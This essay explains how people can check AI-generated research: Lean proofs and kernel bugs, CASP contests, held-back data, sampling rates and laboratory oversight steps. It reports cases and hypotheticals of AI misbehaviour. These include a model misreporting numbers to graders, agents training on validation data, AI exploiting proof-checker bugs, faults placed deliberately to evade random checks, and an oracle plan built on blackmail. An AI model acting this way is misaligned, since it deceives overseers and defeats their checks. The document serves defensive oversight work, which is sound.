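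| Research plan | Carry out a small part, and ask outsiders what else it might do | Weeks to years | Effects that nobody thought to look for | Often only after the work is under way |

### How a computer checks a proof

A mathematician or an AI writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it independently. Nobody has to trust or understand the system that found the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result.

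The kernel is itself a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. It was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because it exploited a bug. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report of it, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a malicious program could have used the bug to get any statement accepted, true or false. A separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, so a second checker helps but does not make the result certain.

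Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers had fixed it six days earlier, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). An honest proof is unlikely to trigger bugs like these, but an AI rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit them.

Checking a formal proof usually takes little computing power, but a few proofs need very large computers. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, describes examining the proof at Anthropic's request. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and compiling the proof took a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Writing a formal proof used to take the most work, but Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician*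 that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. People could check the other roughly 400 only by reading them. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

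The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error (a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse) had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Tired readers often miss such errors, but Lean's kernel would reject any step that depended on one.

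We can't infer the error rate in the remaining papers from three withdrawals in a day, because nobody could have read 400 research papers by then. One mistake caused all three withdrawals, so a reader with limited time should start with the results that other papers depend on.

Lean code also doesn't guarantee that a computer has checked a paper's main result. Xena counts about 38 theorems, out of 290 with Lean code (13%), for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

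The same question arose in December, when OpenAI posted six papers and a Lean proof about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a public build report in which Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is all that a disproof needs. The six papers make broader claims, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist, and anyone who builds on those claims can't rely on the Lean proof.

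### How a checked proof can prove the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it has no way to check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake quickly, because Lean would reject every attempt to prove the statement.

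A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero but mistakenly requires *a* to be greater than 0 and less than 1. No whole number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A reader would notice the contradiction in a single line, but might miss it if it came from two definitions hundreds of lines apart.

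So a person has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading a few lines. In 2026 the company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the theorem. He considered the success of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. That success is good evidence against accidental mistakes, because many of them would have made the theorem false, but it is much weaker evidence against definitions that someone chose to make the theorem easy.

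Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that might be written to deceive. A person supplies the statement, and the tool checks that the AI's code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. This prevents the AI from proving a different statement unnoticed, though Kumar's bug could defeat comparator too.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage. One danger is that a mistaken definition in a shared library affects every statement that uses it. A proof can also pass every formal check in Lean without crediting the people whose ideas it uses. In August, mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over some of its results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest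 math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

### Blind contests and protein structures

Biologists check predicted protein structures against measurements, because no program can confirm a structure by logic alone. Since 1994 they have done this every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). Laboratories that have determined a structure, or expect to soon, give the organisers the protein's sequence and hold back the structure. The organisers publish the sequence, teams submit their predictions by a deadline, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures.

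The main score is

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4,

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 Å of their measured positions, and the other terms use 2, 4 and 8 Å. If the percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 in the 2020 contest. Jumper and colleagues reported a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

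CASP is an independent check because nobody can fit a system to unreleased answers, and a persuasive explanation earns no points. AlphaFold did so well in 2020 that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. One test used a protein whose structure no one knew, so DeepMind could not have obtained the answer in advance. Andrei Lupas's laboratory in Germany had collected X-ray data on the protein but had failed for ten years to work out its structure. With AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, the laboratory solved it in about half an hour.

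A contest measures a method's average accuracy on the proteins that laboratories happened to solve that year. To check one particular prediction, a biologist needs a measurement of that protein, but she may not need its whole structure. If the prediction places an amino acid where a drug binds, she can swap that amino acid for another and see whether the binding weakens, at a small fraction of the cost of solving the structure.

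Even a full experiment can depend partly on the prediction it is meant to test. In X-ray work, the detector records how strongly the crystal scatters the rays in each direction but not the relative timing of the waves, which biologists need to calculate where the atoms are. They often fill in the missing timing from a predicted structure, so the resulting map tends to resemble the prediction even if the prediction is wrong. To guard against this, they can leave out part of the prediction and see whether that part reappears in the map.

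### Molecules, data and papers

A chemist can check a candidate molecule by making it and measuring what it does. To check a ranked list, she should also test a few molecules that the system ranked low or left out. Whoever runs the test should not know how the system ranked each molecule. Some molecules produce a positive result by interfering with the test, so a second test that uses a different method is worth the extra cost.

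For a data analysis, the strongest check is to hold back some of the data, as CASP does with structures. For example, the agent works on 80% of the patients, and someone then tests its conclusions on the other 20%. Another good check is to shuffle the labels that mark which patients received the treatment and run the agent's code again. If the code still finds a treatment effect, the effect comes from the code.

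Rerunning the reported analysis is a much weaker check than testing the result on held-back data, because it doesn't reveal analyses the agent ran and left out. Suppose there is no real effect, and an agent tries twenty independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A colleague who reruns only that analysis will get the same numbers. Held-back data would usually expose the false positive, and so would a complete log of what the agent tried, as long as the agent can't edit the log.

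A reader can't check a literature synthesis with a measurement, but can open each cited paper and confirm that it exists, supports the claim and hasn't been retracted. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which Weikuan Gu and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers drew on retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The test used GPT-4o, now an old model, but it still shows that confirming a paper exists isn't enough, because the retracted papers were all real.

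Checking the citations also can't reveal what the agent omitted. To find omissions, someone who hasn't seen the agent's report has to search the literature, and then the papers they find can be compared with the ones the agent cited.

### How often research agents are right

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested a research agent that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours before writing a report. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined and interpreted findings, though this was the smallest group. Newer agents may well do better overall.

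The agent was least reliable when interpreting results, which its readers would also have found hardest to check. They can rerun code or open a paper, but they have no similar test for an interpretation. The average accuracy of 79.4% also makes a report sound safer than it is. If a conclusion needs five statements to be true, each is right 79.4% of the time and the errors are independent, all five will be right only 32% of the time (0.794⁵). These figures come from ordinary errors and do not count omissions, because the scientists judged only what the agent had written.

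### Research plans

Plans are the hardest results to check because their most important effects haven't happened yet. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised conversation with Wentworth, considers a researcher who asks an oracle for ways to cure cancer and intends to reject any harmful plans. The researcher might fail to recognise the harmful ones, or might have to read an enormous number of plans to find a good one. Wentworth argues that most plans powerful enough to work would involve gaining resources or power in ways that conflict with human values.

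Ngo replied that the same argument would apply to winning at chess, which computers do without seizing power, so Wentworth still had to explain why curing cancer is different. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Solving a hard problem in pure mathematics would then be fairly safe, but starting a billion-dollar company would not.

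A third commenter imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster at chess. The oracle advises the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The player thinks this is small talk, but the grandmaster takes it as a threat to reveal an affair and loses on purpose. Checking the chess moves would not reveal the trap. A reviewer might have caught it by asking what each step was for and removing any step without a good answer. In a research plan, such a step might be an extra reagent or a request to send a sample to a particular laboratory.

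### How many outputs to check

A laboratory that receives thousands of outputs can't test all of them. If a share *p* of the outputs has a fault and someone checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of outputs have the fault, 59 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. If 1% have it, the laboratory needs 299 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed is about 3 divided by the fraction of outputs that have the fault.

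A system can pass 59 checks and still have a fault rate just under 5%, which would mean nearly 500 faulty outputs among 10,000. The formula also assumes that a check always detects a fault. If checks detect only half of the faults, the laboratory needs 119 checks instead of 59. If the system has learned to produce faults that pass this particular check, more checks of the same kind won't help.

Random checks are poor at finding a single fault that a system has placed deliberately. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, 59 random checks have a 5.9% chance of including it, and a 95% chance takes 950 checks. The odds improve if the system places faults repeatedly. With one fault in every batch of 1,000 and 59 checks per batch, the laboratory has a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one within 12 batches, but the first fault may already have done damage by then.

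The laboratory would do better to concentrate on the outputs where a fault would matter most. If only 20 of the 1,000 could lead to serious harm, it can check all 20 with about a third of the effort. It should still check some of the others at random, because people may misjudge which outputs are dangerous, and it should keep the system from finding out which outputs will be checked.

### Whether a true result is safe to act on

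A check can confirm that a molecule blocks its target without showing that it is safe or effective in patients. Drug developers test for toxicity in cells and animals, then in a small group of people, and only later run large trials to find out how well the drug works. The same sampling arithmetic applies to these trials. If 299 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only reaction rates above 1%, so nearly 10,000 in a million patients could still be harmed.

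In an example from Wentworth, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion power generator, and the design works. But someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and the user never asked about that. The AI need not have deceived anyone, and more tests of the generator's power output would not have revealed the problem.

People therefore have to check safety against a list of possible harms instead of the original request, and they can test only for the harms on the list. Yudkowsky's claim is strongest here, since a system that knows more than its readers could produce a design whose dangers would not occur to them. Safety is easier to check for a result with few direct effects, such as a theorem in pure mathematics, than for a new material that may end up in buildings and rivers. People can also limit the risk of a first attempt, for example by making a milligram of a compound in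 a fume hood before a factory makes a tonne, but this won't reveal a harm that appears only after years of wide use.

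## How to organise human oversight

A laboratory can have a good check available and still not use it, because the agent's report has already persuaded people by the time anyone thinks of checking. The order in which people do things therefore matters a great deal. A laboratory that uses a research agent can work through seven steps, and a journal or funder can ask for evidence of them:

1. Fix the question and the output format.
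2. Write down which result would justify which action.
3. Look at the data before the system's prose.
4. Have someone who hasn't read the explanation run the check.
5. Record where everything came from.
6. Match the scrutiny to the stakes and to how easily people could undo the action.
7. Name a person who may refuse.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Some have randomised trials behind them, and others rest mostly on arithmetic or a few telling cases.

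### Before the system runs

For now, people should probably choose the question themselves, though the evidence is mixed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. In this test, by contrast, the models were better at finding the directions a field went on to pursue than the concrete approaches it took. This measure counts a good idea that nobody pursued as a miss. But expert reviewers, who judged the proposals blind, gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

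The wording of a question can also affect the model's answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of a loop in which a clinician's first guess steers the model towards a wrong answer, and the model's confidence then seems to confirm the guess. Scientists can avoid some of this by leaving the answer they hope for out of the question, although the paper presents its safeguards as ideas that still need testing.

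The output format should put data, ranking and prose in separate files, so that people can open one without the others. This takes an hour or two. The main drawback is that the laboratory may miss a useful finding it didn't ask for, so it can allow one extra file for unexpected findings and open that last. The method fails when the laboratory's question leaves out something people care about, such as whether a drug that hits its target also hits anything else.

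Next, the laboratory writes down what it will do with each possible result. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Researchers then began to register their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit. Trials also changed in other ways during those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

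With an agent, the written plan also helps guard against a persuasive report, because people set the threshold before they read it. They can still change the threshold afterwards, but they have to say why. The plan takes little effort to write. It fails if it is vague ("proceed if the results look promising"), and it can't cover a result that nobody foresaw. The laboratory should treat such a result as a new question that needs new data.

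### What people see first

Reasons and references can make wrong advice harder to resist. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on questions, first alone and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted 92% of the wrong recommendations that came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of those that came with one. When their own answer had been wrong, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. The advice with citations may also have been more convincing in other ways.

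If we take the results at face value, a citation makes physicians 43 percentage points more likely to accept right advice and 57 points more likely to accept wrong advice. It therefore improves accuracy only if the AI corrects a physician's mistake at least 1.3 times as often as it contradicts a right answer. An AI that is usually right will meet that condition. But the citation still leads physicians to accept most of the wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected, and oversight is meant to catch that advice.

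Written explanations did less harm in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), but they didn't help people spot errors. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving people more information, in the form of separate advice for each type of input, made them less likely to overrule the system when it was wrong.

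*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, that help explain these results. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when using them to check the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests that what readers see early should be easy to check, such as a page number, a line of code or a plot of the raw data, rather than three paragraphs on why a hypothesis is plausible, which give them no easy way to test it.

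A stronger measure is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing*. *AI Watchdog* reports that these measures reduce over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment on judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias among 373 participants, particularly those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, but wrong suggestions still misled 32.3% of those with experience of AI and 40.2% of those without.

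Whether the human or the AI gives an opinion first may matter less for average accuracy than for the worst cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. When wrong suggestions influenced them, it was mostly because the AI's output came early and with little help interpreting it.

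Deciding first is still worthwhile, partly because it leaves a record. If a chemist wrote "probably inactive" on Monday and "promising" on Tuesday after reading the agent's report, a colleague can ask what changed. But deciding first also irritates people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts earlier research in which people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. If a laboratory makes scientists record a judgement before seeing every minor output, they will soon type anything to get past the form.

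Scientists often can't form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. A biologist, for example, has no opinion about 200 unfamiliar sequences. She can still look at the measurements and scores before reading the AI's prose. The blind reviews in *IdeaTaste* give another reason to read the prose last. The AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so the quality of the writing was a poor guide to whether the idea would work.

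### Who runs the check and what they record

A system's account of its own work can mislead a reviewer, even one who is looking for cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to take forbidden shortcuts. Automatic graders flagged several solutions. After skimming what the model had written about them, peralice suspected that the graders had bugs. The code showed that the graders were right. The model had misreported some of the numbers in its solutions, and the actual numbers changed what the solutions did.

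The person who runs a check should therefore receive the materials and the question without the agent's explanation. In a laboratory, the checker would receive samples labelled with code numbers. A journal could send one reviewer the data and code before the manuscript. This takes a second person's time, often several days. It fails easily in a small group, where the checker hears the agent's argument over lunch, so a colleague in another building is a better choice.

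When several people judge a result, they should write down their views before they talk. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then revise their scores. For judgements held with strong confidence, estimated agreement with other researchers rose from 53% before the discussion to 68% afterwards. Some of the disagreements were misreadings. Agreement doesn't make a judgement right, but judging alone first brings out errors that a group discussion from the start might hide.

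The record should include the version of the system, the exact question, the data, every command the agent gave to its tools, and the results it discarded. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows why the discarded work and intermediate steps matter. It had AI models direct machine-learning experiments and audited the complete logs for cheating. The most common violation, at 33% of the invalid submissions, was training on data set aside for validation, which would have looked like a good result to someone who saw only the score.

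Such a record is easy to store where the agent can't edit it, but it takes a lot of work to read. The step fails if nobody opens the logs, or if people read the agent's summary instead.

### How much scrutiny, and who may refuse

A check is worth doing if

*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of the check,

where *p* is the chance that the result is faulty, *d* is the chance that the check would catch the fault, and *L* is the loss from acting on a faulty result. If *p* is 5%, *d* is 80% and *L* is $50,000, the check is worth up to $2,000. If the laboratory could undo the mistake for $1,000, the same check would be worth only $40.

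The formula has two limits. People usually estimate *p* from ordinary errors, so the estimate is too low if training has selected for outputs that get past readers. Also, nobody can sensibly put a value on a loss such as a patient's death or the release of an organism that can't be recalled. For actions that risk such losses, the laboratory should require the check whatever *p* is, and proceed in stages.

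Checking outputs more closely when the stakes are higher saves money on trivial ones, but it fails when people divide a large action into small steps. Ordering a gene, making a little of the protein and then making more may each look easy to undo. Whoever sets the level of scrutiny should consider what the whole sequence would lead to before approving the first order.

Somebody must also have the authority to refuse an action, because people can feel bound to act on results they doubt, as two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would. A laboratory can prevent this by naming a person who may refuse without having to prove that the result is wrong. Ideally, that person's own project doesn't depend on the outcome.

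Refusals delay work, and some of them will stop good work. But the reviewer is more likely to fail by approving everything. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends using deliberately wrong AI recommendations to train clinicians, and a laboratory can test its approval process in a similar way, by planting errors. If the reviewer catches ten out of ten planted errors, their true miss rate for such errors could still be as high as 26%, so one exercise is not enough. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards.

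### Other models as checkers

A second AI model can read every log and every line of code, which no person has time to do. How much to trust its assessment depends on what it is assessing.

Models have done badly at judging research plans by reading them. *TASTE*, by Baig and colleagues, tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, and the pairs were limited to those where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Fable 5, the best model, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations (about 10 percentage points) of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

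The human figure is only approximate because it comes from scores that different researchers gave to the two proposals. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used very little reasoning and no web search. The experts could also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

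Models did much better when they could run experiments. In *TasteVal*, a model chose experiments for eight machine-learning problems and a second AI carried them out. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by at least two human experts. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Attempts at these problems are scored quickly, so a model can try again after a bad result, but someone reading a research proposal gets no such feedback.

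An agent's ranking of its own ideas also deserves some doubt. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose 415 small experiments based on seven papers, forecast the results and rank the experiments. A separate program then tried to run them all, including the lowest-ranked. The agents' first choices matched the most valuable experiments more often than random picks would. But Kanke could not show that the ranking was any better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. Even the advantage over random picks depends on other models' judgments of the experiments' value.

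The safest way to use a model is to have it search for specific faults that a person can then confirm. In Jaffe and Sherburn's audit, for example, a fresh copy of an AI auditor examined each run with access to all the logs, and people confirmed every submission it flagged. Confirming the flags removes false alarms but doesn't reveal what the auditor missed, so people should also read a random sample of the runs it passed. The auditor was built on Opus 5.5, which was also one of the models under test. A model from another developer would be less likely to have the same blind spots.

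A checking model should not see the agent's explanation either. If developers trained the agent against an AI grader, that grader is an especially poor choice of checker, because the agent may have learned exactly which outputs the grader scores highly.

### What institutions are doing

Peer review, the check that most scientists rely on, is running short of reviewers. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, reports about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and predicts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list for STOC 2027 shows 1,665. The committee has 99 members, so if each paper needs three reviews, each member has about 50 to write before outside reviewers take a share. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

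According to the STOC committee, AI lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC therefore limits each author to five papers, publishes all submissions with the authors' names, and requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. All authors must be human and must disclose any substantial use of AI. Reviewers may use language models too, but they remain responsible for their reviews.

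The committee describes its rules as experiments. The video tests whether an author understands the result, not whether the result is true. It also adds to the material reviewers could check, and watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours. Submissions doubled despite the limit of five papers per author, though they might have risen even more without it.

Other conferences have different rules. ICLR lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. This reduces the reviewing load by screening people instead of results, so a newcomer with two good papers has to hold one back. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires every paper to include a statement on AI use, even if the authors used none. It also forbids reviewers from generating their reviews with a language model or delegating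 their judgement to one.

Banning AI models from peer review leaves reviewers to read a growing number of papers without help. If models are allowed and most reviewers choose the same one, a paper that gets past that model gets past all of those reviewers. For its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an automated review of their own papers, which helps them find errors early but could also show them what the model flags. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, argues that conferences, journals and repositories should re-examine their roles because papers written almost entirely by AI are increasingly reaching the standard of major conferences.

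Funders, publishers and governments have mostly made rules about disclosure and about who is responsible for a wrong result. These rules do little to help people find wrong results. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and said it would not regard applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own ideas. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to disclose their use of AI and does not accept AI systems as authors. The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in 2024, hold researchers responsible for the AI output they use and advise against substantial use of AI in peer review.

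Institutions could do more by shifting checking from reviewers to authors, who now have AI to help them. A journal could refuse to send a paper for review until the authors supply the thresholds they set in advance, the agent's full log, and the name of someone who ran a check without reading the agent's explanation. Authors could fake some of this, but it would at least help a reviewer with two hours decide what to check.

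### An example with 200 protein binders

Suppose a laboratory wants a small protein that binds to and blocks a receptor involved in inflammation. A research agent will deliver a ranked list of 200 designs for such proteins, called binders, with a written case for the top five. All the figures are invented.

Before starting the agent, the team asks for proteins of at most 100 amino acids that attach to the outer part of the receptor. It asks for the sequences and scores in one file, the ranking in a second and the written case in a third. The team leaves its favourite design from last year out of the request.

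The team then writes down its plan. A design passes if it occupies half of the receptors at a concentration below 100 nanomolar and a second test by a different method gives the same result. Designs that pass go on to tests in cells. If fewer than three of the first 40 pass, the team drops the whole batch.

A data manager opens the first two files and leaves the third closed. She takes the top 20 designs and 20 more at random from the other 180. She adds four proteins known to bind the receptor and four known not to, and gives each of the 48 a code number. Making and testing them costs $7,200 at $150 each, compared with $30,000 for all 200 designs. The technician who runs the tests has seen neither the ranking nor the written case.

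When the data manager decodes the results, all eight known proteins have behaved as expected. Seven of the top 20 designs pass, as do two of the 20 random ones, so the team continues. If the ranking were worthless, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 6% of the time, so the ranking probably helps, but the evidence is not strong. Two of the top five designs, which had a written case, pass, compared with five of the next fifteen, which had none. These rates are similar, but five designs are too few to settle whether a written case makes a difference. The random sample suggests about 18 binders among the lower 180, with a plausible range from 2 to 57.

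The agent's log shows that it scored the designs with three programs but ranked them by only one. The data manager ranks them again with the other two and finds that eight of the top 20 change. She sends a few of the replacements for testing.

The team now reads the AI's written case for the first time. In it, the AI argues most strongly for design 3, which failed, and says that design 1, which passed, needs no test against related receptors because its shape is so distinctive. If the team had read this first, it might have repeated the test on design 3 until it passed and skipped the extra test on design 1. The team runs the extra test because a protein that blocks the wrong receptor could harm a patient.

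Tests in cells need only the team leader's approval, since a mistake there sets the work back by only a week or two. Before any design is tested in an animal, a colleague from outside the project must approve it.

The procedure would not catch a design that passes the binding tests but does harm nobody tested for. It would also probably miss the best design if the agent had placed it near the bottom of the list, because the random draw had only an 11% chance of including it. The team could instead have read the written case and tested only the top five, for $750. It would have found the same two binders but learned nothing about the other 195 designs. That might be sensible for a team that needs one binder and intends to test it thoroughly regardless of the agent's claims.

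### A predictor that returns only coordinates

The procedure is much shorter for AlphaFold 2, which writes no explanation and has no known reason to please anyone.

| Step | Research agent | Coordinates-only predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Question and format | Write both down | Check that the sequence is current. The software fixes the format. |
| Actions decided in advance | Keep | Keep, and include the confidence score that would make a test unnecessary |
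| Data before prose | Keep | Drop |
| Checker who hasn't read the explanation | Keep | Drop. An ordinary measurement is enough. |
| Provenance | Full log, including discarded results | Software version, sequence and date |
| Scrutiny matched to stakes | Keep | Keep |
| Person who may refuse | Someone outside the project, for actions that are hard to undo | Whoever already approves the experiment |

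Deciding which predictions to test before seeing their confidence scores still matters. A biologist who has just seen a score of 92 may conclude that she never needed the experiment. She is less likely to do so if she wrote beforehand that a drug-binding site needs a measurement whatever the score.

The dropped steps are needed again when an agent delivers the same structure with its own commentary. When the predictor is used in a search for new designs, the laboratory should instead add tests of some lower-ranked designs, as the data manager did with the binders. A search that keeps the best 20 of 10,000 designs will tend to keep those whose scores are too high by chance, even without any intent to mislead, so the laboratory should expect the selected designs to perform worse than their scores suggest.
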